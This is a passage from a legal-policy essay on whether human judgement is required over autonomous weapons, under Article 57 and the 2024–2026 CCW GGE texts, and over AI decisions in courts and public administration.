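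The two tests often give the same answer. Both would allow a weapon that targets radars on an empty salt flat and forbid one that targets a common type of lorry among thousands of civilians. They differ in a case Wood describes, in which an anti-tank weapon may misidentify some construction vehicles as tanks. Wood thinks its use can be lawful if destroying the tanks is militarily critical, no more discriminate weapon is available and the risk to civilians does not outweigh the advantage. The ICRC would regard the attack as indiscriminate if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger strikes, regardless of the military value of destroying the tanks.

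### Could a duty of human judgement cost lives?

If machines made fewer mistakes than the people they replaced, a non-delegation rule would leave civilians worse off. Schmitt and Thurnher warned in 2013 that a ban could forfeit weapons that would reduce civilian harm. Jensen thinks the law should demand the "best application possible" of its rules, not merely the best that humans can manage. He quotes the lawyer Charles Trumbull, who observes that machines do not become tired, frightened or angry, or seek revenge for dead comrades. Kurosaki adds that the law cannot strictly require soldiers to die to protect civilians, but an army can risk losing a machine. He also argues that the humanitarian purpose of the Martens Clause, which opponents of such weapons usually cite, would favour a weapon that spared more civilians.

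Wood illustrates the argument with an attack on an enemy command centre in a city. The centre contains many military staff and between five and ten civilians, such as cleaners and secretaries, and destroying it would justify up to twenty civilian deaths. The attacker can drop a precision-guided bomb, which will kill everyone inside and may damage the offices next door, or send a small autonomous drone armed with a gun. The drone recognises uniforms very reliably but weapons less reliably. It will probably kill three to five of the civilians, because it can mistake a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. If ten civilians are inside, the bomb would kill five to seven more of them than the drone. Wood concludes that the attacker is legally obliged to use the drone, since Article 57 requires feasible precautions to minimise civilian harm.

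One objection is that the bomb kills civilians incidentally, while the drone aims at them. Wood answers that only the commander acts, and the commander directs either weapon at the same lawful target, the command centre. In Wood's view, the drone merely executes a process after launch, as a shell follows its trajectory. This answer works if the attack is on the building. But the drone leaves the building standing and shoots people one at a time, and the commander knows in advance that some of them will be civilians. If each shot counts as a separate attack, as the ICRC's position suggests, it is much harder to say that the shots at the cleaners had a military objective.

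The example is also less damaging to a non-delegation rule than it looks. The commander has already weighed three to five civilian deaths against the value of the command centre, so a rule that only required human judgement of proportionality before launch would permit the drone. To prohibit it, the rule would have to require a human to decide whether each person in the building was a lawful target. Even under that rule, an operator watching through the drone's camera might recognise a mop. If a reliable link were available, the duty to take precautions could require the attacker to use it, and fewer civilians might die than with either of Wood's options. Autonomy has the advantage when jamming cuts the link, the attack is too fast for an operator, or the operator makes the decisions worse.

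Human review can add errors as well as prevent them, which matters for any rule that lets machines recommend but makes humans decide. Suppose a machine acting alone would attack the wrong target in 30 of 1,000 cases, and unaided officers would do so in 50. Officers who review the machine's recommendations might prevent 10 of its errors and add 4 of their own, which leaves 24, six fewer than the machine alone. Or they might prevent 10 and add 15, which leaves 35, five more than the machine alone. In *Beyond the Ban*, Trabucco and Heller rightly compare autonomous weapons with human soldiers rather than with a perfect application of the law, and the comparison should also include soldiers who work with machines.

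Counting errors makes more sense for distinction than for proportionality. Investigators can often establish whether a vehicle was a tank, but two competent commanders may disagree about whether an attack was proportionate without either being wrong. A machine might forecast civilian deaths more accurately than any officer, which would be a good reason to use its forecast. But that accuracy would not show that the machine was better at deciding how many civilian deaths would be justified to destroy a bridge.

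Looking only at error rates also ignores the number of attacks. Schmitt and Thurnher expected autonomous weapons to need fewer personnel and to fight at a pace human operators could not match. An army that halved its rate of wrongful attacks but carried out four times as many attacks would commit twice as many wrongful ones.

### "Those who plan or decide"

The most serious difficulty for Jensen is that Article 57 places the duties to verify, choose and refrain on the people who plan or decide on an attack. Other clauses name nobody. They say that "constant care shall be taken" and that an attack "shall be canceled or suspended", and are easily read as duties that an army could fulfil through a machine. The drafters could therefore leave the subject out when they wanted to, but they named one for the duties that demand the most judgement. The drafting history doesn't help Jensen either, since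 the delegates he cites were arguing over which officers should bear the burden.

Kurosaki would answer that the drafters named people because only people could plan an attack in the 1970s. That is probably true, but the wording still stands. Until states amend the treaty or agree on a new reading of it, the historical origin of a phrase is a weak reason to disregard it. Kurosaki's call to explore an alternative approach reads more like a proposal for future law than a description of current law.

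The "reasonable commander" is much less of an obstacle. The phrase is not in Article 57, and it supplies a standard of comparison, like the reasonably careful driver in a traffic case. A court could ask whether a driverless car braked as a careful driver would have. It could likewise ask whether a reasonable commander would have approved what a weapon did.

The American version fits the text better, because it keeps a person in the role that Article 57 describes. The person who decides to use the weapon must refrain if the attack may be expected to cause excessive harm. An expectation can rest on test results and probabilities, so the text does not obviously require the person to foresee every target. It does seem to require them to weigh the expected deaths against the expected advantage. An officer who left this weighing to the machine, and launched because the machine was usually right,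 would have decided upon the attack without making the judgement that the article seems to require. Jensen could reply that relying on a proven system is a way of making that judgement. This is plausible for verifying a target, where reliance on instruments is normal, but much less plausible for weighing deaths against advantage.

The United States suggests that merely activating a weapon might not be an attack, which creates a difficulty for its position. If so, and no human does anything after activation, it is unclear who decided on the eventual attack. The United States could point to the commander who ordered the operation, but that commander would then need to have known enough about the likely targets and nearby civilians to judge what harm to expect.

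The same demand applies to anyone who relies on a machine's assessment. In *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, a Lieber Institute commentary, Kobi Leins and Helen Durham ask whether commanders can be expected to know how to question data that private companies own and manage. A commander who knows only that a system was 98 per cent accurate in the supplier's tests has a reason to trust it in general, but knows little about how accurate it would be in a town where most of the lorries are civilian.

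## The view that a new rule is needed, and the wordings proposed

Supporters of a new instrument can point out that governments already agree on general statements about humans and weapons but read very different duties into them. This argument does not depend on whether the ICRC or the United States reads Article 57 correctly. Russia and Austria, for example, could both sign a sentence that requires human control. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia called human control over autonomous weapons important for complying with IHL, but wanted each state to choose the forms and methods of that control. Austria held that humans must always remain in control, and warned against "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations".

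States also disagree about when the human has to act. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic and unofficial transcript, covers a debate in the GGE's final session a few days earlier. Israel argued that people can exercise judgement through a weapon's design, its operating limits, the planning of the mission and the decision to activate it. Canada thought that they could act before or during the attack, depending on the context. Bangladesh wanted human judgement to remain meaningful "in relation to the circumstances in which force is applied". An engineer who designs a weapon years before anyone knows where it will be used can hardly exercise that kind of judgement.

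A member of the German parliament asked its research service when human involvement in a decision to use force amounts to effective and legally sufficient control. The answer, Deutscher Bundestag's *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), accepts that people can do some of the legal weighing in advance, but reports ethical and legal concerns about decisions that someone has to make in the specific situation. No treaty explains what effective control consists of, so the paper discusses possible criteria, including foreseeability and a real chance to intervene, and treats their legal status as a separate question.

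Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, reports that some delegations objected in March 2026 to terms such as "human control" because existing IHL does not contain them. Pakistan replied that the test should be whether a safeguard addresses the problems of this century. That is a fair reply if governments are making new law, but it doesn't help if they present their text as only a restatement of existing law. The delegations never agreed on which they were doing.

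A new treaty also carries a risk for anyone who accepts the ICRC's reading of Article 57. If it imposes a duty of human judgement on its parties, a state that does not join can argue that the duty did not exist before. The drafters could add that the treaty only clarifies existing obligations, but a government that denies those obligations would have good reason to oppose that wording.

### One approval, six hours

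A hypothetical case makes the proposed wordings easier to compare. At 08:00 an operator approves an area of 12 square kilometres, mostly orchards, in which a loitering munition may attack self-propelled guns for the next eight hours. Footage from that morning shows several guns and no civilians. The operator judges the risk acceptable and launches the munition. The shelling stops at 10:00, and by noon forty fruit pickers have gone back to work. At 14:00 the munition finds a gun under the trees and destroys it, killing nine of the pickers. The data link worked all day, but nobody checked the orchards again.

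The operator made a legal judgement at 08:00, but nobody considered at 14:00 whether nine deaths were excessive for one gun. A useful wording would make clear to the operator whether the 08:00 judgement was enough.

### Responsibility, control and judgement

Under the guiding principle of 2019, humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons. The principle does not specify who must judge, what they must judge, or what they must know. It also doesn't specify when they must judge, because it applies across the whole life of a weapon. An army could comply by recording the operator's name. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), the campaign group Stop Killer Robots tried to close this gap by arguing that responsibility is meaningful only if people have meaningful human control over the weapon.

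The British organisation Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" into this debate in 2013. The phrase sets a much higher standard for what an operator must know than the guiding principle does. Stop Killer Robots treats an adequate understanding of a system's effects, in the context of its use, as a key component of such control. The operator understood the munition and the orchards as they were at 08:00, but not as they were at 14:00, so a campaigner would probably say that control had lapsed. Someone else could reply that an operator who chose the target type, the area and the number of hours had exercised plenty of control. The answer depends on what "meaningful" means, which people dispute.

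Control is also different from judgement. An operator who can stop the munition at any moment but never considers whether to has control but is not exercising judgement. If the link had failed at 08:05, the operator would have judged carefully but lost control. A rule about legal judgement needs to cover both cases, and "meaningful human control" fits the second better.

US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This judgement concerns the use of force in general, and because the requirement applies to design, a weapon could meet it even if nobody exercised that judgement. A separate passage requires those who authorise or operate such weapons to act with appropriate care and in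 accordance with the law of war. The United States has explained that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible because the right level differs between weapons and situations. The orchard strike would comply if the munition let the operator set sensible limits and the operator took appropriate care in setting them. American commanders would decide whether appropriate care includes another look at noon.

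The directive is internal policy, so it gives other states no rights and the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking them. Promises that refer to it therefore depend on its current wording. Varella quotes the reported terms of an OpenAI contract with the Pentagon, under which the company's models will not independently direct autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or "Department policy requires human control". A policy that requires appropriate judgement may not require human control in many cases.

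At the GGE in March 2026, the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, as Varella reports. Many delegations thought this too weak to protect civilians. For legal judgement, the wording improves on the directive because it requires a person to exercise the judgement, not merely to be able to. But it does not specify when the person must do so. The operator at 08:00 acted in good faith, and the dispute would again be over whether care required a second look.

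In 2023 the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom circulated draft articles on autonomous weapons. The articles apply existing IHL to the weapons' design and use. They prohibit, among other weapons, those designed to attack civilians and those designed for attacks for which no human command would be responsible. They also list precautions, such as limits on a weapon's targets, area and time. A commander must ensure, on the information available, that an attack respects distinction and proportionality, but no article requires a person to weigh a particular strike or renew an earlier judgement. The articles would prohibit the orchard strike only if the harm expected at 08:00 had been excessive. An operator who knew that it was picking season, and that the shelling might stop, should perhaps have expected more harm than the footage suggested.

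### The ICRC's prohibitions and limits

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) proposes two additions to the GGE's draft. Both are meant to reduce what can go wrong after the legal judgement is made. The first would prohibit autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or whose target profile represents people. The second would restrict the targets of all other autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships.

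These limits remove the cases in which an early judgement about the *target* goes out of date, such as that of lorries an army borrows for a few hours, but they leave open who must judge. They change nothing in the orchards, because a self-propelled gun is a military objective by nature and remained one from 08:00 to 14:00, while the number of people standing near it changed.

The ICRC also supports the ban on targeting people with an argument from human rights law rather than the law of war. Police forces could acquire such weapons, and human rights law allows lethal force only as a last resort, a standard that a machine triggered by someone's presence can hardly meet. The ban is clear and would be fairly easy to apply, but it goes further than a rule on delegation because it would also forbid some strikes that a human had judged with great care.

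During the final session, the ICRC clarified its position, which narrowed the gap with its opponents. It told the United Nations meeting that IHL does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself, but does require people to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. On that reading, someone must limit in advance what the munition can do, but need not operate it at the moment of the strike.

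### The GGE text from 2024 to 2026

The GGE's Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced a "rolling text" in 2024 and revised it as the talks went on. According to Digital Watch, the version of 8 November 2024 would have prohibited the use of autonomous weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". A government could still have argued that a given context required very little human control or judgement.

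Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that In den Bosch asked governments in 2025 whether compliance with IHL always required direct control or oversight while a weapon selected and engaged a target, or whether people could sometimes exercise judgement and control indirectly, for instance before the weapon selected anything. The orchard case raises the same question, and the later drafts moved towards the second answer.

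By 18 December 2025 the prohibition was no longer in the text. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) stated that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure compliance with international law, and followed this with measures that states "should" take. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* notes that the Chair had also moved the phrase from the part on existing IHL to the part on obligations specific to autonomous weapons. Supporters of new law could welcome the move, but it gave more reason to worry to anyone who thinks that existing law already demands human judgement.

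The first measure on the list, paragraph 7A, was for states to operate these weapons under a responsible chain of command and control. This included "ensuring assessment of legal obligations by a human", who was to pay special attention to the consequences of the weapon finding, choosing and attacking targets by itself. No other negotiated text has come so close to a rule on legal judgement itself.

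Yet the orchard strike satisfies it. "A human" can be anyone in the chain, including a legal adviser who studied the munition in the spring. That person must assess "legal obligations", which is less specific than deciding whether this attack is lawful. The paragraph sets no time for the assessment. In another part of the draft, states were asked to make sure that operators and their superiors understood what the weapon could do, but it didn't require the person making the legal assessment to know what was happening in the orchards.

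Other paragraphs of the December draft were stricter on the operator. One prohibited using a weapon if its effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL". Another asked states to restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, so that the people responsible could anticipate and control the effects. Using a weapon for eight hours over working orchards in picking season would have been difficult to defend under either paragraph. Much of the draft's practical protection therefore came from paragraphs that did not mention legal judgement, and some of these were not kept.

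The GGE adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. The South Korean news magazine Hankyoreh 21 (한겨레21), in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), compared the report with the draft of 5 June and found that many safeguards had been removed. The table combines the magazine's findings with the Chair's account of the changes.

| Subject | Drafts of December 2025 or June 2026 | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|
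| Human element | "Human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" |
| Unforeseeable effects | No use if nobody can anticipate and limit the effects as IHL requires | Absent |
| Repeated strikes | A limit on how many engagements a weapon carries out by itself | Absent |
| Understanding the weapon | Operation must be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable | People must be able to understand the use and anticipated effects |
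| Unlawful weapons | No manufacture, acquisition, stockpiling or transfer | Absent |
| Later modifications | A review of changes that affect targeting functions | Absent |

Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged that the result did not fully reflect the group's progress but was a sufficient basis for starting negotiations.

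The loss of the paragraph on unforeseeable effects matters most for the orchards. According to Hankyoreh 21, Israel argued that IHL requires a reasonable effort to assess expected harm from the available information, but does not require states to foresee a weapon's effects before using it. The United States thought the paragraph repeated another one, which said that states may use these weapons only in accordance with the law. Austria did not see the problem, since the paragraph had long been in the text without objections. Israel's point has some force against a demand for exact prediction, but nobody can assess expected harm without anticipating what the weapon may do. The word "reasonably", which Canada suggested for a neighbouring paragraph, would have addressed much of the concern.

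The new word order, "control and human judgement", attracted more attention. Israel had objected that "human judgement and control", read as a single idea, suggests that a human controls the weapon continuously. The United Kingdom argued that armed forces use many kinds of control, not all of them human, and that the critical thing is to keep human judgement in applying the law. Portugal and Pakistan feared that the new order would leave room for control by the machine itself. Their fear is reasonable, but the change is less damaging to a non-delegation rule than it looks, because "human" still modifies "judgement".

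Pakistan had explained the difference between "human judgement" and "human control" in September 2025, in probably the clearest statement any government has made on the subject. Human judgement, in Hankyoreh 21's summary, means deciding whether a target is lawful, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive and whether the attacker has taken feasible precautions. Human control means being able to act on those decisions by starting, stopping or changing the attack. If the GGE had adopted these definitions, "human judgement" would have meant legal judgement, and the phrase it adopted would have been close to a non-delegation rule.

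During the last week, the Chair proposed a sentence that partly did this. Judging from the delegates' comments, it allowed direct or indirect human control, provided that humans determined whether the law would be complied with in light of the anticipated effects. Bangladesh wanted this to be more than a general legal assessment. New Zealand, with the ICRC's support, wanted people to act on the determination. One proposed edit would have required them to "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment" for as long as the system operated. Singapore objected that no human can intervene meaningfully when a missile is seconds away. That example fits air defence, but in the orchards two hours passed between the pickers' return and the strike, and the operator had a working link.

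It is less certain whether the sentence on human legal assessment survived. According to the United Nations transcript for 3 September, the Chair split a subparagraph in two and kept both parts, because some delegations thought its opening words were the most important. This description fits the December wording, which opens with the chain of command and continues with the legal assessment, so the assessment was probably still in the draft that day. More cuts followed. Presenting the adopted report a week later, the Chair spoke of a requirement of control and human judgement and "a specification of how" people exercise them, but did not mention a human assessment of legal obligations. Neither speech shows whether the sentence survived, so this has to be checked in the adopted text, document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

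It is also unclear what happened to a paragraph on mission parameters, which would have barred a weapon from materially changing its own targets or limits without human approval. Hankyoreh 21 lists it among the deletions, but Türkiye was still explaining how it understood a paragraph on that subject on the afternoon of 4 September. Either delegates removed it in the final hours or the magazine counted a rewording as a removal.

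The wording on users' understanding of a weapon also changed. Under the December draft, states were to ensure that the people using a weapon understood its capabilities, limitations and effects. The Chair told delegates on 3 September that understanding is difficult to ensure, so states would now ensure only that the weapon "can be understood". An operator who could have learned how the munition behaves around people but didn't might satisfy the new version.

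The orchard strike probably complies with the adopted report, even if the report kept the sentence on legal assessment. A human exercised judgement at 08:00, and the report weakens or omits the measures that would have forced a shorter mission or a second look. Several governments also stated on record that the text does not require constant supervision.

The report's definition of an autonomous weapon creates a further gap. It covers any combination of weapons and other technology that can find, choose and lethally attack a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Before the adoption, the Chair explained that a system can still meet the definition if a person chooses a category of targets and the system picks from within it (United Nations transcript, 4 September). The munition over the orchards is therefore covered. If the operator had chosen a particular formation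 of guns at 08:00, the system might have fallen outside the definition, even though the pickers could have walked up to those guns too.

Decision-support software also seems not to be covered, as long as a human operator intervenes before the strike. An officer who approves a recommendation after two seconds, without considering the pickers, has intervened but has not made a legal judgement.

Aurel Sari points to the opposite problem in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated". The adopted wording requires only that they operate together, so it may cover loose networks in which one sensor finds a target, a second system validates it and a third fires. The components in these roles can change during the day, so an operator at 08:00 might not know which sensor would identify a target at 14:00,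 let alone how often that sensor was wrong.

### A narrow rule, as an illustration

The following wording is the author's illustration, and no government has proposed it. It combines the December draft's human legal assessment, the campaigners' emphasis on knowledge, the ICRC's limits and the idea of a continuing judgement from the edit that Singapore opposed.

> (1) Before an attack in which a system selects or recommends the targets, a person with authority to prevent the attack shall judge whether those targets are military objectives and whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated. (2) That person shall have current information about the area and shall understand what the system recognises, what errors it makes and what it may do after activation. (3) The judgement covers only the targets, area and period that the person set.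 If feasible checks show, or would have shown, a change that could alter the judgement, the system shall not strike until a person has judged again. (4) A system's output may inform the judgement but shall not replace it.

The orchard strike violates the third paragraph. The link was working, and anyone who looked at the footage after noon would have seen the pickers. If the operator had looked at 13:50 and decided that destroying the gun was worth the risk to the pickers, the strike would have complied with this rule. It might still have been disproportionate, but a human would have made that legal mistake.

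If the link had failed at 09:00, no check would have been feasible, and the assessment would depend on what the operator could expect at 08:00. Pickers tend to return when shelling stops. An operator who knew this would have had to count the pickers' likely deaths when setting an eight-hour period, and would often have had to choose a shorter one.

Under the rule, a crew may switch on a system that shoots down incoming rockets and need not approve each interception, because they can judge the targets and the risk beforehand. The munition searching for radars on an empty salt flat is also allowed. Software may count the pickers, estimate how many of them a strike would kill and recommend a smaller warhead. A weapon may also call off an attack by itself, because the rule restricts who may decide that a strike is lawful, and calling off an attack does not involve deciding that.

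The proposed rule forbids a munition that detects the pickers at 14:00, calculates that nine deaths are acceptable to destroy one gun, and attacks. Jensen and Kurosaki would object that the rule forbids this even if most commanders would have reached the same conclusion. The rule also forbids an officer from approving forty recommendations in an hour without considering the facts of each, which the GGE's definition would probably not cover.

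The wording leaves open the dispute between the ICRC and the United States over whether to weigh each possible strike or the use of the munition as a whole, since "the expected civilian harm" can mean either. The rule also has a drawback. If the approved period ends while the link is down and the guns are shelling a town, the munition has to stop attacking until someone can judge again, even if it can tell gunners from fruit pickers.

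## The view that the rule should also cover courts and public authorities

A person accused of a crime has a right to be heard, whereas nobody appears before a commander to argue that an attack would be disproportionate. Article 14 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty of 1966 with more than 170 parties, entitles people to a fair and public hearing by "a competent, independent and impartial tribunal" in criminal cases and in civil disputes about their rights and obligations. Supporters of a wider non-delegation rule argue that only people can form such a tribunal.

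### Does "tribunal" mean a person?

The UN Human Rights Committee monitors the Covenant, and its interpretation in *General Comment No. 32* (2007) defines a tribunal as "a body, regardless of its denomination" that is established by law and independent of government and parliament. This definition doesn't mention humans, but the Committee explains independence through rules on how judges are appointed, paid, promoted, retired and dismissed, none of which makes sense for software. A government could reply that these rules protect people from pressures that don't affect software, and that a machine would need different protections. The wording supports the view less strongly than Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which at least places its duties on people.

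The Covenant is clearer about detention. Article 9 requires the police to bring anyone they arrest on a criminal charge promptly before "a judge or other officer authorized by law to exercise judicial power". The word "officer" ordinarily means a person, and bringing a prisoner before a program would serve little purpose if the police could run it from the station.

The Committee has also criticised trials by "faceless judges", whose names the accused never learns. It objected partly because these courts often excluded the public and restricted defence lawyers. The criticism seems to count against an anonymous machine too, though the Committee did not conclude that anonymity alone makes a trial unfair.

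Satterthwaite (2025), the UN's Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, told the General Assembly in *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems* that the guarantee of a fair tribunal in Article 14 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights "requires access to a human judge". Special Rapporteurs are independent experts, so her reading does not bind states, and she supports it mainly with the views of judges she consulted rather than the treaty's wording. Vos (2025), the head of civil justice in England and Wales, said in *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls* that an AI is probably not an independent and impartial tribunal under the European Convention on Human Rights, though he saw arguments on both sides.

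### Reasons for wanting a human judge

The case law most strongly supports the argument about hearing the parties. Under Article 6 of the European Convention, which resembles Article 14, a court must properly examine each side's arguments and evidence. In *Why a Human Court?*, Górski (2023) argues that AI cannot do this in complicated cases. When someone sues over harsh criticism, for example, the judge has to decide whether the words went beyond the exaggeration society accepts, and society's limits change. Górski makes an exception for orders to pay undisputed invoices. Górski repeatedly ties the essay's conclusions to the AI of 2023, and models have improved enormously since then, so this argument needs new evidence.

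Another version of the argument rests on legitimacy and dignity rather than on what machines can do. Satterthwaite reports that Pakistan's Supreme Court wrote in 2025 that justice owes its legitimacy to the belief that "a fellow human has truly listened, understood and acted with conscience". In *AI in the Courtroom*, Lefley bases a similar argument on human dignity, which includes protection from dehumanising treatment. This is persuasive for a murder trial but much less so for a speeding ticket that arrives by post. People also differ on whether they want a human to decide. Vos used to think the public would never accept machines making decisions that call for empathy, but now accepts that some parents might prefer a machine to decide custody because it would take the emotion out of the decision.

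Courts must also give reasons. Some of the judges Satterthwaite consulted said that AI cannot reason and so cannot give a reasoned decision. Vos describes experiments in which machines gave equally compelling reasons for deciding the same case either way. If so, a machine's written reasons are poor evidence of why it reached its result. Human judges rationalise too, but the losing party needs the real reasons in order to appeal, so a justification that had no influence on the decision weakens the appeal.

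On independence, Vos argues that a machine's programming and training determine its response. Górski replies that education, background and prejudice shape human judges too, and that independence means freedom from undue outside pressure. Technical safeguards could in principle protect a machine from it. Górski even sees an advantage in machines, since experts can inspect the data behind a system but not a judge's mind. In practice, companies often refuse such inspection. Satterthwaite notes that American courts admitted evidence from the gunfire detector ShotSpotter in 200 criminal cases while its developers kept the source code secret.

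Górski's comparison also leaves out scale. A government that wants to influence a thousand judges has to pressure many of them, and some will refuse or go to the press. If one system decides every case, one change to it can alter every later verdict. Even software that only assigns cases can cause suspicion. In Poland, one draw by such a system gave 56 cases to a single judge and few or none to others, and the authorities had not published its source code. A Warsaw court referred the matter to the EU's Court of Justice. The danger of central control remains however capable machines become, so it is a better reason for a lasting rule than the claim that machines judge badly.

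The last argument is about who answers for a decision, since a program can't be removed from office as a corrupt judge can. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has a commission on the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ), which recommends that the state pay for a program's mistakes. But paying compensation afterwards doesn't mean that anyone made the judgement. CEPEJ's *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025) would also leave constitutional questions to human judges, even if AI could answer them, because the answers affect how citizens have chosen to govern themselves.

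### What existing rules forbid

UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, has written guidance for courts too. The 2024 draft of its *Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts and Tribunals* cites a 2023 survey in which 44 per cent of judicial operators used AI tools at work, but only 9 per cent said that their organisations had provided guidelines or training. CADE's *UNESCO issues global guidelines on the use of artificial intelligence in courts* describes the final version as placing human judgement at the centre of judicial decisions.

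The table compares these texts with the main laws and with a policy of China's Supreme People's Court.

| Rule | Legal force | What it forbids | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection regulation, Article 22 | Binding | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects based solely on automated processing | Such decisions if a law authorises them, a contract needs them or the person explicitly consents, with safeguards |
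| French data protection act, Article 47 | Binding; the rule on courts dates from 1978 | Court decisions that assess someone's behaviour on the basis of automated profiling | Many automated administrative decisions, but not decisions on administrative appeals |
| EU AI Act | Binding, but the duties for court systems start in December 2027 | No general ban on AI in judging | AI that helps courts apply the law, with human oversight |
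| Council of Europe AI convention | Not in force | No specific decisions | How each state protects judicial independence and human rights |
| CEPEJ guidelines | Advice | Delegating decisions, legal reasoning or the assessment of evidence to generative AI | Drafts and summaries that a judge reviews |
| UNESCO guidelines | Advice | Use without meaningful human oversight | AI support for research and administration |
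| China's Supreme People's Court, opinion of 2022 | Policy for Chinese courts | AI deciding cases in place of judges, however advanced it becomes | AI results as a reference for judges |

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an official might avoid it by signing whatever a machine recommends. In *Are rights sufficiently human in the age of the machine?* (Vos, 2024), a French administrative judge describes how officials can meet the requirement for human involvement by signing off on a machine-prepared list of many decisions.

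In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case involving SCHUFA, a German credit agency that used software to calculate how likely people were to repay their debts. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that only the bank had made a decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The test is therefore whether the score in effect determined the outcome, even if a person formally made the decision. The same test distinguishes delegation from advice. The Court did not specify how strong the reliance must be. An official who overrules the software once in fifty cases might be exercising judgement or only correcting obvious mistakes.

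The AI Act classifies systems that help judges interpret facts and law, and apply the law to a case, as high-risk. The duties for these systems include human oversight. A recital, which explains the Act but creates no duty, adds that the final decision must remain "a human-driven activity". The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, as Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* (2026) reports. The amendments that made this change took effect in July 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists new prohibited practices and stronger enforcement powers among the other main changes, but no rule that reserves judgments to humans.

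The Council of Europe's convention is further from taking effect. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, Japan and Israel, but not China. Only the EU has ratified it, in May 2026. To take effect, the convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states, and the EU is not a member state. Vos points out that the convention's general duty to protect human rights does not give people any new right against automated decisions.

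China's policy has the firmest wording in the table because it rules out AI judges however far the technology advances. Yet Satterthwaite reports that AI tools in Chinese courts monitor and evaluate judges' decisions, which rewards judges for following the tools' outputs. The CEPEJ guidelines are meant to prevent this by allowing judges to decline AI suggestions without justifying their decision. Two countries can therefore ban AI judges in nearly the same words but leave human judges with very different amounts of freedom.

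### Decisions that machines already make

Public authorities have gone much further than courts in automating decisions. Vos notes that AI already decides the amount of many pensions and social security benefits, and that people generally don't object. He remembers a school debate in which most speakers thought the public would never accept speed cameras. Many drivers now receive fines from camera systems with little or no human review. These systems apply a fixed rule to a measured speed, such as 62 in a 50 zone.

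Germany's general administrative law makes this distinction. Since 2017, an authority may issue a fully automated decision if legislation permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. A separate provision lets tax offices issue automated assessments, but officials take over when there is a reason to examine an individual case. Software may thus apply a tax rate but not decide whether collecting the tax would be unfair. These rules are ordinary legislation, so parliament could authorise more automation.

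Other countries set different limits on automated decisions, or none. Sweden's general law on administration allows authorities to decide automatically and does not include Germany's exception for discretion. Australian social security law has long allowed the department's head to arrange for a computer program to make decisions. It treats each decision as that official's own, so in law the official has made thousands of judgements that no human has considered. In 2018, France's Constitutional Council held that an authority may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

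Courts have mostly automated the work around the judgment. Brazil had more than 80 million cases awaiting judgment, according to Satterthwaite, and its Supreme Court's VICTOR system assesses admissibility in seconds, compared with an average of 44 minutes for a human. Some states use or are considering automated decisions, supervised by a human judge, for high-volume cases such as air passengers' complaints. CEPEJ suggests trials of generative AI in payment orders, small claims and standard fines, but wants a human to make every legal determination and approve every output. Human review saves no time if the reviewer repeats the full 44 minutes of work, and a reviewer who spends only a few seconds may be approving the output without judging it.

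Private arbitration allows more experiments because the parties choose who decides. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association began to offer an AI arbitrator for construction disputes decided on documents alone. Both sides must agree to use it, and a human arbitrator reviews the draft and issues the award, so this is not full delegation. French law requires an arbitrator to be a natural person. But the European Court of Human Rights lets people waive some of their fair-trial rights by freely agreeing to arbitration. If two companies may give up a public court, it is hard to see why human rights law should always prevent them from giving up a human arbitrator. This argument depends on consent, so it does not extend to criminal defendants or to civilians who live near a military target.

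### Is an appeal to a human enough?

Defenders of automation reply that a machine may decide first, as long as anyone dissatisfied with the decision can take the case to a human. Vos gives the example of an injured person who might prefer an immediate award of damages from a machine to a two-year wait for much the same award from a judge. The machine's award would be even more attractive if the person could still appeal to a human judge.

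Article 14 seems to permit automated decisions at some stages of a civil dispute. The Human Rights Committee requires a tribunal to determine civil rights and obligations "at least at one stage of the proceedings", and it applies this requirement to decisions on social security benefits. It does not apply the requirement to deportation, so someone ordered to leave a country by an automated system would have to rely on other guarantees.

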